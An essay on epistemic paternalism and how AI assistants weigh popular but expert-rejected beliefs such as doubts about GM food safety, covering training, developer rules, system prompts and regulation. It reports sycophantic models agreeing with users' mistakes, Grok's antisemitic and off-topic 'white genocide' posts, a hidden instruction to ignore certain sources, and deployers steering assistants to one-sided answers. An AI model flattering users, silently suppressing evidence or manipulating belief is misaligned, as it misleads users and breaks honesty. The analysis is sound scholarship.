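# Epistemic paternalism and AI assistants that give popular but expert-rejected beliefs less credit

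## Goldman's idea and the AI answers it is applied to

Epistemic paternalism means intentionally interfering with someone's inquiry, without their consent, for their own epistemic good, so that they end up with truer or better-grounded beliefs. The more familiar choice paternalism interferes with people's choices or actions, as when a state makes drivers wear seat belts for their own sake. The American philosopher Alvin Goldman opened the modern discussion with a 1991 paper, "Epistemic Paternalism: Communication Control in Law and Society", in which he defended some of the ways courts, schools and regulators control information. People now ask AI assistants many factual questions, including some on which much of the public disagrees with the relevant experts. When an assistant declines to present the two views as equally credible, someone may object that this is epistemic paternalism. Whether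 the objection is right, and how much it matters if it is, depends a good deal on exactly what the assistant says.

### One question, four replies

Take a user who asks an assistant whether genetically modified (GM) food, meaning food from organisms whose genes scientists have altered in the laboratory, is safe to eat. The assistant could reply in four ways:

- With an equal-credit answer, which presents the popular view and the expert view as equally well supported. The user reads that many people consider GM food unsafe and that many scientists consider it safe, finds a few considerations under each heading, and learns nothing about which set is the stronger.
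- With a weighted answer, which gives the popular view and the reasons for it, and adds that experts reject it and why. The user reads that people worry about allergies and about effects that might take decades to appear, and then that researchers have looked for such harm and have found essentially no evidence of it.
- With a one-sided answer, which leaves out the popular view or the evidence that people offer for it. A plain "yes, it is safe", with some supporting studies and nothing else, is an answer of this kind.
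- With a refusal. The assistant calls the matter controversial, perhaps, and suggests a doctor or a government website.

These kinds of answer overlap. An answer that mentions the public's worries in half a sentence, only to dismiss them, is technically weighted but nearly one-sided. Still, most of the disagreement about AI assistants and popular beliefs is easier to follow when it is clear which kind of answer people mean.

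The expert view in this example is fairly secure. *Americans Don't Trust Scientists' Take On Food Issues*, a piece from the Illinois public broadcaster WILL, reports that there is essentially no scientific evidence that GM food is worse for health than other food, and cites a National Academy of Sciences report to the same effect. This leaves open whether GM crops harm the environment or give seed companies too much power, and some people who call GM food unsafe may have those worries in mind as well.

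The equal-credit answer is an example of false balance, which means giving two positions equal standing when the evidence for them is very unequal. A standard example is a television debate between one climate scientist and one person who denies that the climate is warming. Every sentence in a falsely balanced answer may be true, but a reader who sees two lists of the same length will tend to infer that the question is open. Equal standing is not a fault when the question really is open. If the user had asked whether GM crops are good for small farmers, the answer would depend on the crop, the country and what counts as good, and an even-handed reply might be accurate. Calling an answer falsely balanced therefore requires a judgment about the evidence, so a defender of weighted answers can't use the label as a neutral argument against someone who doubts the experts.

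Distrust of GM food is a majority belief in some countries and a very common one in others. In an international Pew Research Center survey, a median of only 13 per cent called GM food safe, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Trust in scientists high globally, Pew survey finds* (2020). The highest share was 31 per cent, in Australia, and in eight countries more than half of the public called it unsafe. Genetic Literacy Project's *51% of Americans say GMO-derived food is unhealthy* (2020) reports that in October 2019, 51 per cent of US adults told Pew that GM food is worse for people's health than other food, while 41 per cent thought it made no difference. Some years earlier, 57 per cent of Americans had told Pew that GM food was unsafe to eat and 37 per cent that it was safe, according to Pew Research Center's *Public Opinion About Food*. Among scientists belonging to the American Association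 for the Advancement of Science, 88 per cent called it safe, the Augusta Free Press reported. In the European Union, 51 per cent take a negative view of "innovative" food products, a wider category than GM food, and 39 per cent a positive one, according to Cyprus Mail's *Europeans remain wary of innovative foods despite recognising benefits* (2026). The other usual examples of popular beliefs that experts reject fit less well. Only minorities in the United States reject evolution or think childhood vaccines unsafe. Support for nuclear power there has grown in recent years, so an assistant that plays down its dangers may by now be agreeing with the majority.

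### The judge and the jury

Goldman starts from the principle that a person should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have, and collect more whenever doing so takes almost no effort or expense. Few philosophers dispute this. It seems a short step from there to a second principle, for cases where one person is trying to settle a question and another, whom Goldman calls the controller, decides what evidence reaches them. The second principle is that the controller should pass on all the evidence, at least as far as getting at the truth is concerned.

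Goldman denied the second principle. According to Jackson's *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?*, whose formulation later writers have used, Goldman claimed that a controller sometimes need not hand over all the relevant evidence, if withholding some of it makes the other person more likely to believe the truth. Goldman's main example is the American criminal trial. The Federal Rules of Evidence let a judge keep certain material from the jury, such as the defendant's past crimes, on the ground that it would mislead them. In a passage that Pritchard (2013) quotes in *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value*, Goldman describes such rules as meant "to protect jurors from their own 'folly'", much as parents put dangerous toys out of a child's reach.

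A jury can be more accurate with less evidence, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the rest of the trial evidence supports a credence (a degree of confidence, from 0 to 1) of 0.30 in the defendant's guilt, which is odds of 3 to 7. Suppose an earlier conviction, properly weighed, doubles those odds to 6 to 7, a credence of about 0.46. If jurors hear of the conviction and multiply the odds by ten, they arrive at 30 to 7, or 0.81, which is 0.35 too high. If they never hear of it, they stay at 0.30, which is 0.16 too low, so the judge does better to withhold it. But if jurors who hear of it only triple the odds, they arrive at 9 to 7, or 0.56, which is 0.10 too high, and the judge should let them hear it.

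The principle about a single person still holds, since jurors who weighed everything correctly would only lose by the exclusion. The case for exclusion rests on an empirical claim about how badly jurors misjudge this particular sort of evidence, and the controller has to get that claim right. Likewise, when an assistant leaves an alarming but weak study out of its reply on GM food, the omission helps the user only if they would have given the study far too much weight.

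The jury is an imperfect example of what Goldman wanted to illustrate. Pritchard points out (and says that Goldman saw this too) that the jurors' better beliefs mainly benefit defendants, whereas a seat-belt law protects the people it restricts. Jackson doubts the judge's motive. A judge wants the guilty convicted and the innocent freed, and would probably lose interest in correcting jurors' false beliefs if those beliefs served that end better. Bernal and Axtell (2020), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, the introduction to a collection of essays on the subject, compare jurors with scientists who run blinded experiments, in which the researchers do not know which subjects received the treatment. Both accept a role that they know involves some ignorance. Someone who asks an AI assistant about dinner has not accepted such a role, or at least not so plainly. Pritchard still counts the jury as a genuine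 case, because the court controls what the jurors learn, does not ask them first, and does it to give them more accurate beliefs. That seems fair, so long as nobody treats the public's general acceptance of jury rules as acceptance of the same control elsewhere.

### Schools, advertisements and the news

Goldman thought epistemic paternalism turns up in many places. He observed that health classes do not give "equal time to drug pushers". Schools that keep creationism out of the curriculum may be doing something similar, though Goldman conceded that constitutional limits on religion in US public education complicate this example. Regulators stop companies from making false claims in advertisements, partly to keep buyers from believing them. Editors decide which stories to run and how to cover them.

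The phrase about equal time comes close to the problem of the AI assistant, but the school cases are more like the one-sided answer than the weighted one. When a biology syllabus leaves out creationism, pupils get the experts' view and never meet the rival one in class. The weighted answer is more like a teacher who explains what creationists believe and the arguments they give, then shows why biologists reject them. People can also approve of the syllabus without approving of one-sided answers for adults. Bullock, in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, distinguishes soft epistemic paternalism, which concerns people whom the interferer judges incapable of making decisions about their own inquiry, from the hard kind, which concerns people whose decisions about it deserve respect. She suggests that a child's education may fall under the soft kind. Interfering with the inquiry of a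 competent adult who asks about GM food would clearly be hard paternalism.

In a later paper in *Social Epistemology*, Goldman (2009) arranges the ways people pass on information along a line from private conversation to the courtroom, where a judge controls what the jury may hear. Newspapers, blogs and electronic platforms with their "gatekeepers" fall somewhere between. An AI assistant is hard to place on this line. The exchange looks like private conversation to the user, but a developer's decision about how the assistant should treat GM food affects everyone who asks about it. That makes the developer look more like someone writing a rule of evidence than a friend with opinions. The business that deploys the assistant can also add instructions, and the assistant composes the reply, so up to three parties may count as the controller.

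In the collection that Bernal and Axtell introduce, the philosophers Clinton Castro, Adam Pham and Alan Rubel apply the idea to Facebook's efforts against fake news, and conclude that these are paternalistic but permissible. Bernal and Axtell trace the underlying debate back to Plato, who defended a "noble lie" for the good of the city, and to John Stuart Mill, who wanted opinions to compete freely.

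### What "epistemically better off" means

Goldman judged all these practices by a single standard, veritism, which holds that true belief, along with the avoidance of error, is the only basic epistemic good. Evidence, justification and other epistemic goods are valuable because they lead to it. In his 2009 paper, he ranks believing a true claim as best, suspending judgement as next best, and disbelieving it as worst. He extends this ordering to degrees of confidence, so a credence of 0.90 in a truth has more value than one of 0.70, and a low enough credence may have negative value.

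In the running example, assuming GM food is safe, a user who comes away 0.9 confident of its safety scores better than one who comes away at 0.7, and a user left at 0.5 by the equal-credit answer scores worse than both. The score depends only on the user's final confidence, so a one-sided answer that produces 0.9 scores the same as a weighted answer that produces 0.9. If the one-sided answer is more persuasive, it scores higher on this one question.

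Many people will feel that this leaves something out, and Pritchard, who is broadly sympathetic to Goldman, suggests that the missing thing is understanding. A child whose house has burned down can learn from a parent that faulty wiring was the cause. The child then has a true belief and knows why the house burned, in the sense of being able to repeat the reason, but doesn't understand why without some grasp of how faulty wiring can start a fire. Pritchard holds that understanding takes either real skill or overcoming a real obstacle, and he argues that such achievements are part of a good life. The extra value of understanding may therefore be ethical, so even someone who accepts veritism about purely epistemic value could have reason to promote understanding as well as true belief.

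This gives the weighted answer an advantage that does not depend on how persuasive it is. A bare "yes, it is safe" gives the user about as much understanding as the parent's explanation gives the child. An answer that discusses the worry about allergies and explains how researchers checked it gives the user at least the materials for understanding, though the user may not use them.

### From withholding evidence to interfering with inquiry

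Goldman's concept of epistemic paternalism was narrow. Jackson reconstructs it as withholding evidence from someone, without their consent, to make them more likely to believe truths or avoid errors. The weighted answer isn't paternalistic by that definition, because the assistant withholds nothing and presents both the popular view and the reasons for it. It could count as paternalistic only after philosophers broadened the definition over the following decades.

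Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, whose 2013 book extended Goldman's defence, replaced the single act of withholding with three conditions, which Bullock adopts. A practice is epistemically paternalistic if it interferes with people's freedom to conduct their inquiry as they see fit, does so without consulting them, and aims to make them epistemically better off. Joly Chock and Matheson, in *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism*, illustrate the second condition with the school curriculum: other people decide what students will learn without asking them first. Jackson prefers "consent" to "consultation", because someone might ask your opinion, hear you object, and interfere anyway. Because the third condition concerns aims, an interference that was meant to improve someone's beliefs but failed is still epistemic paternalism, though probably an unjustified case of it, as Croce (2018)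 explains in *Epistemic paternalism and the service conception of epistemic authority*. Calling a practice epistemically paternalistic therefore doesn't condemn it, and Ahlstrom-Vij and Goldman both thought that some instances were acceptable.

Defining epistemic paternalism by "interference" instead of "withholding" makes it cover much more. Bullock lists four methods. The first is withholding information. The second is forcing it on people, as when a doctor tells a patient something about their condition that the patient asked not to know. The third is deception, as when teachers present Newtonian mechanics as the complete account of motion so that students will find quantum mechanics easier later. The fourth is coercion, such as threatening someone until they read the literature. Jackson adds some gentler methods. A philosophy teacher might explain two theories fairly, then talk at length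 about the virtue of simplicity and deliberately leave out the value of explanatory power, so that the class drifts towards the simpler theory. The students have all the evidence about both theories, but the teacher has influenced how they weigh it. The order in which facts are presented can also matter, and Jackson cites work on patients choosing between treatments, who may make better decisions when the most important information comes first.

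The weighted answer may be a case of epistemic paternalism. The assistant gives the user everything and then adds a verdict on how much each part is worth, which looks at least a little like what the philosophy teacher does. Unlike the teacher, who hides a relevant consideration, the assistant includes the reasons for its verdict, and this difference may be decisive.

Jackson also noticed that the three conditions let in too much. Suppose you write a book on the philosophy of mind, a professor assigns it, and some of the students change their views for the better. You have affected their inquiry, nobody asked them whether you should write the book, and you presumably wrote it to improve what people believe. Yet writing a book is hardly paternalism. Nor is the talkative neighbour a paternalist, however many unrequested facts you take home. So she considers a fourth definition, on which epistemic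 paternalism is intentionally and significantly interfering with someone's inquiry, without their consent, for their own epistemic good. She finds this promising and still too vague, because it does not settle how large an interference has to be to count as significant, or what exactly the person would have to consent to. (In the case of the book, she suggests, the students' consent to the course may be what matters, and a reader who picks the book up in a library has chosen to read it.)

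Both additions matter for the assistant. Significance is a matter of degree, and the four replies differ in how much they intervene. Leaving the popular view out altogether is a larger intervention than reporting it along with the experts' reasons for rejecting it. Intention is a problem because a judge who excludes evidence knows why, whereas the intention behind an assistant's reply on GM food can be unclear. The reply is the product of training and instructions, and it might lean towards the experts because somebody at the company wanted users to have more accurate beliefs, because somebody wanted to avoid embarrassment, or because the training text leaned that way. Only in the first case would the reply meet Jackson's definition.

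## How assistants are made to give popular beliefs less weight

The intention behind a reply is hard to identify partly because many people influence the reply. Some choose the text that the model learns from, some rate its answers during training, some write the developer's rules, and a business that deploys the model may add instructions. When the assistant searches the web, the search engine also affects what it reads. Some of these influences lead the assistant to give popular beliefs less weight, and others lead it to give them more.

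### Training text

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of web pages, books and other writing. Nobody enters "GM food is safe" as a fact at this stage. The model can then continue a sentence about GM food as a textbook would or as a worried parent on a forum would, and the likelihood of each depends on the collection and the wording of the prompt.

If developers only trained a model on text written by the public, it would give popular beliefs a good deal of weight. Lin, Hilton and Evans tested this in *TruthfulQA* (2021), using 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. The best model answered 58 per cent of the questions truthfully, against 94 per cent for humans. The largest models were generally the least truthful, probably because they had learned the misconceptions better. Those models are now very old, and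 the researchers chose questions that models were likely to get wrong, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a current assistant would perform. Text written by the public still contains common misconceptions, though.

Developers decide what goes into the training text and how often to train the model on each part. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown and colleagues, 2020) reports that Wikipedia made up about 0.6 per cent of the text available for OpenAI's GPT-3, but 3 per cent of the text used in training. Wikipedia's editors give little space to views that reliable sources reject, so training the model on more Wikipedia probably moves it towards the expert view on GM food, even if nobody at OpenAI intended that.

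### Ratings of answers

Next, the model writes several answers to the same question, people or other models rate them, and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. The developer chooses the questions, the raters and the raters' instructions.

In a research exercise that OpenAI describes on its alignment blog, participants ranked several answers and then rated six criteria that an answer might meet, on a scale from -10 to 10. A positive number meant "do this", a negative one meant "avoid this", and the size showed how much the participant cared. On a criterion such as "says that scientists consider GM food safe", six raters might give 8 and four might give -8. The average would be 1.6, which suggests near indifference even though all ten care a lot. Someone still has to choose whether to train on the average, the majority's view or the view of raters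 who know the science.

Training on people's ratings can also favour popular beliefs. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that raters tend to prefer answers that match the user's views. Both raters and models trained to predict people's preferences sometimes chose a well-written answer that agreed with a user's mistake over a correct one. OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users. The company said that a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed. A developer that relied only on what users like could end up with an assistant that agrees with whoever is asking, so written rules serve partly to correct for this. Developers can build the rules into training by having a model score answers against them.

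### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI publishes its rules for how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. The company says it is training its models to follow the document, but the models in its products do not yet fully reflect it. Its stated goals include helping users, preventing serious harm to people, and protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm". A given rule might therefore be meant to improve users' beliefs, protect the company, or both.

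The most relevant rules are in a part headed "Seek the truth together". One of them asks the assistant to take an objective point of view by default. In the wording that OpenAI published in 2025, the right approach depends on the type of question:

- On factual questions, the assistant should concentrate on evidence and clear sources.
- On topics with several perspectives, it should describe the significant ones fairly, particularly those that reliable sources support. It should give the strongest argument for each and divide its attention according to how much acceptance and support each has.
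- On moral questions, it should generally explain the relevant laws, norms and cultural views without taking a side, although it should say plainly that such things as slavery and genocide are wrong.

The safety of GM food seems to belong under both of the first two headings. If the assistant treats it as a factual question, it could give a weighted answer, or a one-sided one that never mentions the popular view. If the assistant treats it as a topic with several perspectives, it would include the popular view, but the space given to that view would depend on whose acceptance counts. Going by Pew's surveys, the popular view would get about half of the answer based on acceptance among the US public, and at most an eighth based on acceptance among scientists. The preference for reliable sources suggests that OpenAI has something like acceptance among scientists in mind, but the rule does not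 settle it. The space a view gets is also different from the credit it gets, since an answer could spend most of its length on people's worries about allergies and still conclude that the worries are unfounded.

A second rule is that the assistant should generally present a particular perspective when a user asks for it, such as the best case against GM food. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) quotes a sentence to this effect, about fulfilling requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, as an example of a rule that people could interpret in many ways. For one thing, the sentence doesn't settle whether the assistant should volunteer that experts reject the case it has just made.

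OpenAI's honesty rules also treat it as misleading to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. An answer on GM food that omitted the scientific consensus would clearly break this rule, but one that omitted the popular view might not, since learning that many people are worried may add little to a user's understanding of whether the food is safe. Leaving out an alarming study is harder to classify. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*, a report on the February 2025 version, calls it naive or disingenuous to imply that "important context" can be separated from controversy. That criticism is fair for GM food, where people disagree about which context matters (the toxicology, the seed companies, or the absence of studies lasting a lifetime).

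OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in October 2025 the company added examples to the text for users who express distress or ungrounded beliefs. The assistant should acknowledge these users' feelings without reinforcing inaccurate ideas. That guidance deals with signs of delusion and mania, so applying it to someone who avoids GM corn would be a stretch. An update of 18 August 2026 is more relevant because it clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, such as the one in a user's question about why GM food causes allergies.

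A written rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models with 2,360 prompts based on the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and used language models to judge the responses. OpenAI's gpt-4.1 scored 79 per cent on average. OpenAI's models did comparatively well at presenting varied political opinions, but gpt-4.1 scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. The score is a rough guide to how often assistants depart from their rules, because the judging models can misread a rule and OpenAI has since removed gpt-4.1 from ChatGPT.

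OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". On this approach, an assistant should play down worries about GM food only because of what the evidence supports, not because it has concluded that the world needs higher crop yields. But OpenAI still decides what counts as objective, so the rule about evidence also depends on its judgment.

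### Anthropic's constitution

In January 2026, Anthropic published what it calls a constitution for its assistant Claude. Anthropic compares Claude's position to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant, who has to serve people across political and moral divides. By default, Claude should offer balanced information on genuinely contested questions, avoid loaded terms, and generally not volunteer opinions on the most divisive issues. It should also be able to argue for a position in terms its supporters would recognise as their own.

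Anthropic adds that "none of this licenses false balance". It says Claude should be reticent mainly on questions where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, such as the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, as it is about the earth being round, Claude should generally say so plainly, even if some people would rather not hear it.

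Anthropic's wording comes closer than OpenAI's to requiring a weighted answer on GM food, because it doesn't mention how many people accept a view. But while hardly anyone thinks the earth is flat, distrust of GM food is common among educated people, some of whom would argue that the lack of very long studies makes the evidence ambiguous. Claude has to judge whether these people count as informed and whether the gap in the evidence is large enough to matter. Anthropic does not say what level of expert agreement is enough for a question to stop being contested.

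Under the constitution's passages on honesty, Claude should not create false impressions, even through technically true statements or selective framing. This counts against the equal-credit answer as well as some one-sided ones. Claude should also be open about how confident it is. Anthropic wants Claude to help people reason well by their own standards, and warns that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. The constitution also recognizes that seeking the truth can take courage, including the courage to disagree with experts. It therefore doesn't tell Claude simply to repeat the consensus, and Claude could in principle depart from it on GM food if it had strong enough evidence.

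### xAI's instructions to Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has been more suspicious of established sources. In May 2025 it began publishing the system prompts of its assistant Grok, meaning the instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The prompt for Grok's replies on the social network X told it to be extremely sceptical and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". A prompt from July 2025 told it to look for sources representing all parties on contested claims and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and added that it had no need to repeat this to the user. For a time the prompt also told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that line in the same month, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages.

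These instructions might not have changed the answer on GM food. The scientific evidence for its safety doesn't come from newspapers, and a sceptical reader of the studies could reach the same conclusion as a deferential one. But an assistant told to distrust authority starts by giving less weight to a national academy's endorsement. The instruction about media bias also changes, without the user's knowledge, how the assistant weighs evidence.

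xAI started publishing the prompts because of an accident that showed how much a few sentences can do. For several hours in May 2025, Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt.

### What 1,000 people preferred

Most people who use these assistants have no say in the rules. In 2025 OpenAI tried to consult some of them by recruiting about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each participant looked at 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the ideal reply might be a matter of opinion. They ranked four answers to each prompt, explained the ranking, and scored criteria for a good answer, but they did not read the Model Spec. Three of the answers represented different realistic opinions about how to reply, and GPT-4o supplied the fourth.

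OpenAI then had a reasoning model, the Model Spec Ranker, rank the same answers according to the rules. Participants agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement by pairs of answers, random ordering would give 50 per cent. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience or conspiracies.

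The last of these is the closest to an expert-rejected belief about food, and it suggests that people can endorse objectivity in general but still dislike its results in a particular case. A gap alone does not show whether participants wanted harsher or gentler criticism of pseudoscience. The 80 per cent is also less independent than it looks, because OpenAI chose the prompts and the ranker's earlier training included human preference data. OpenAI acknowledges both limitations. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* had already conceded that OpenAI's pilot studies of about the same size did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

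According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI did not adopt two requests that had considerable support. It refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people, because of the risk of individualised political targeting on a large scale, and deferred allowing erotica for consenting adults until it had done more research and product work. The main change it adopted clarified that the assistant may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the politician, party or campaign. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) gives the old and new wording, and both versions prohibit content that exploits the characteristics of an individual or a demographic group for manipulation. According to OpenAI's own release notes for September 2025, public input also led to clearer language in "Seek the truth together".

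Neither refusal has much to do with how much credit an assistant gives a factual belief, but both show that OpenAI made the final decision. OpenAI's reason for caution was that participants had judged single replies without considering what happens when a model gives millions of them. That concern is reasonable, but it would also allow the company to overrule almost any public preference.

### The business that deploys the assistant

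OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the instructions given to its models by authority. In the version of late 2025, OpenAI's root rules come first, followed by its system-level rules, the instructions of the developer (the customer whose website or app uses the model), the user's instructions, and finally guidelines, which even the context of a conversation can override. OpenAI says it prefers to place as many instructions as possible at this lowest level "to maximally empower end users and avoid being paternalistic".

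*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the rules about keeping an objective point of view and presenting perspectives from any point of the spectrum as user-level defaults in the February 2025 version. Either a user or a deploying business can explicitly override such defaults. An organic grocer could therefore tell its shopping assistant to argue against GM food, and a seed company could tell its own to argue for it, so their customers might get opposite one-sided answers from the same model.

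OpenAI defends this latitude partly by arguing that businesses with overly restrictive rules will lose customers to competitors. But customers can only leave over a restriction they notice, and OpenAI acknowledges that users may be unaware of the developer's messages. Someone who asks the grocer's assistant about GM corn may not realise that the experts' view is missing. For ChatGPT and its other consumer products, OpenAI commits to being open about its important rules and to not letting customisation override anything above the guideline level. It encourages outside developers to do the same but does not require it.

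Anthropic also lets businesses adjust Claude's defaults on presenting balanced views, but they may not turn Claude against its users' basic interests or have it deceive users in ways that damage those interests. A debating app could have Claude write one-sided speeches. The grocer's case is less clear, and probably depends on whether customers would take the reply as neutral advice.

### Search results

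When an assistant searches the web, the weight it gives a view also depends on the few pages it reads. The model turns the user's question into a search query, a search engine returns a ranked list, and the model reads and summarises some of the results. The model's wording of the query affects which pages come up, since "GM food safety evidence" will tend to return different pages from "GM food dangers". The company running the search engine determines the ranking, and the developer can exclude sites or tell the model which kinds of source to prefer.

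By default, the Model Spec gives web pages no authority to instruct the assistant. This rule prevents instructions on a page from making the assistant recommend a product, but it doesn't help the assistant judge whether the page's claims about GM food are true. For that, the assistant has to rely on the general preference for reliable sources.

A developer that excludes sources is in the position of Goldman's judge. A crude example came to light in February 2025, when users discovered that Grok had been instructed to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI withdrew the instruction, and one of its senior engineers said an employee had added it without approval. Until then, users who asked about misinformation would have seen an ordinary list of sources, with no sign that some had been left out. A developer that told its assistant to skip anti-GM websites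 would have a better justification, but its users would be just as unable to see what was missing.

### What federal agencies may buy

Developers also face pressure from the US government. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that comply with two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking means that models should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality means that models should be nonpartisan tools, and that developers should not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in their outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

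In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agency spending and management, issued guidance on applying the order. Agencies must write the two principles into their contracts for language models, and they had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Vendors must supply basic documentation about the model and its acceptable uses, and give users a way to report outputs that break the principles. The requirements cover only what the government buys, so a developer can sell something different to everyone else, though it may not want to maintain two sets of rules on what counts as neutral.

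The two principles are fairly easy to satisfy together on GM food, because distrust of it is not tied to either US party. A weighted answer follows the science and takes no partisan side. The principles are harder to satisfy together when a belief that experts reject has become tied to a party or to the government itself. The order uses diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of ideology, and it gives no general test for telling an ideological judgment from a scientific one. An official who distrusts climate scientists could say that an assistant that defers to them has a political judgment encoded in it, and the developer would reply that it was only following the first principle.

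The buyer may even hold the rejected view. In November 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, changed its website to say that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based. Major medical organisations disagreed. A vendor selling the agency an assistant would have to decide whether truth-seeking meant following the agency or the researchers. The exception for judgments that the user can readily see may help a little here. It arguably covers a weighted answer, which shows the user its verdict and reasons, though it does not cover an answer that silently drops one side.

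## Whether declining to give equal credit interferes with a user's inquiry

An assistant that gives users its verdict on GM food, with reasons, will change what some of them believe. That alone doesn't show that it has interfered with their inquiry, and epistemic paternalism requires interference, whatever the motive.

### Influence and constraint

Ahlstrom-Vij defines interfering with someone's inquiry as constraining their ability to access, collect and evaluate information in whatever way they see fit. Goldman's judge clearly does this, since the jurors never hear of the earlier conviction and may not look it up. Changing someone's belief is not interference by itself, because the definition concerns what people are able to do. A friend who argues you out of a belief still leaves you free to read what you like and judge it for yourself.

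The philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi, who opposes epistemic paternalism mainly because of what it may do to people's other beliefs, applies this definition to scientists who inform the public. Scientists have to leave things out, and Joshi doesn't regard leaving out technical details as interference. But suppose some research is too technical for most people to read, and it supports two claims. The researchers present only the claim that leads to the conclusion they want the public to reach, which happens to be true. Joshi thinks this does constrain people's inquiry, much as the judge does. To avoid it, the researchers should give a representative summary of the evidence, so that readers can draw their own conclusions on the questions that interest them. They needn't mention both claims every time, but they must keep the less convenient one reasonably accessible.

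Suppose researchers found that a gene taken from a nut had carried an allergen into an experimental soybean, and the company dropped the crop before selling any. An assistant might leave this out of a reply on GM food to keep the reply short, which is ordinary summarising, or because frightened users would make too much of it, which is closer to what Goldman's judge does. Summarising the evidence representatively also doesn't require summarising public opinion. An assistant could describe the soybean, the feeding studies and the gaps in the research without mentioning that half of Americans distrust GM food, and a user would still have what they need to judge its safety.

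Joshi admits that some cases are unclear, such as a report that states the inconvenient finding but buries it in footnote 38. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, suggests a way to decide them. Suppose people try to persuade you of something they sincerely believe, and deliberately omit a true piece of evidence because they fear it would mislead you. Breakey calls this rational manipulation if you had no compelling reason to expect the omission, and also applies the term when they mention the evidence only in the fine print in order to suppress it. Putting the stronger evidence first is acceptable, and so is leaving out weaker evidence for lack of space, though that excuse is less convincing in a long or repeated exchange.

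Assistants rarely lack space, so a user who has asked five follow-up questions about allergies and still hasn't heard about the soybean has a fair complaint. Breakey's rule depends on the purpose of the omission, which is hard to establish for an assistant, but users can easily check what the assistant does when asked directly. If it describes the soybean in full as soon as a user asks whether a GM crop has ever contained a new allergen, the omission was probably for brevity, but suppression is more likely if it changes the subject.

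### Six ways an assistant could interfere

Each form of interference that Bullock and Jackson describe has a counterpart in an assistant's replies, though some are more realistic than others. The most obvious is withholding. A one-sided answer may leave out the soybean, and an equal-credit answer leaves out how much stronger one set of considerations is than the other. An assistant that refuses to answer withholds everything it could have said, but the user can see that it is doing so.

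Weighted answers are more likely to tell users something they didn't want to know. Jackson's example is giving away the plot of a film to someone who didn't want to hear it, and Bullock mentions smokers who would rather not see the warnings on cigarette packets. An assistant does something similar when a user asks for a GM-free dinner menu and it adds a paragraph on why scientists consider GM food safe. This objection hardly applies when a user asks whether GM food is safe, because the experts' view is part of what they asked about.

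An assistant can also supply all the evidence and still steer how the user weighs it. Jackson imagines a teacher who pushes scepticism, so that students come to care more about avoiding falsehoods than about believing truths, and suspend judgement on many questions. An assistant would do this if it stressed that nobody can prove GM maize harmless for all time, and a user may not notice that the same is true of ordinary maize. Framing has a similar effect. Bullock describes health campaigns that encourage people to examine themselves for cancer by stressing the higher risk for those who don't, instead of the lower risk for those who do. A reply on GM food could accurately open with either the lack of evidence of harm or the lack of lifelong studies.

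The order of the evidence matters most to people who can't judge it. *Toxic online environments are what makes rational persuasion* (2024), a reply to a paper on persuasion, points out that when readers can't tell which side has the stronger reasons, something as minor as which side comes first may decide which one they accept. Most people who ask about toxicology are in this position. If they get an equal-credit answer, their conclusion therefore depends a good deal on the order of its two lists, whereas a verdict gives them another basis for deciding.

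Telling users that all scientists consider GM food safe would be deception, because only 88 per cent of those in the American survey did. A developer might defend this as a simplification, like teaching Newton before quantum mechanics, but physics students get the correction later in the course, and a user asking what to eat probably won't come back for one. True statements can also deceive. In *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, Mitchell and Douglas (2024) describe a woman who knows that a shop is closed and wants a man to think it is open. She tells him only true things, such as its usual opening hours, and lets him draw the conclusion. A developer that knew how lopsided the evidence on GM food was, and ordered equal-credit answers to keep users uncertain, would be doing much the same.

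Coercion is harder for an assistant, because users can usually close the window. Bullock notes that a threat can't directly produce a belief, though it can make someone do things that lead to one. For example, a school might program its homework assistant to stop helping pupils until they read a page on GM safety.

Jackson treats interference as a matter of degree. Telling people something they didn't ask about is at the mild end, followed by handing them a pamphlet. Purposely leaving out facts is more serious, and lying, brainwashing and threats are the most extreme. On this scale, even an unwelcome weighted answer is fairly mild.

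### Tsai's objection to giving reasons

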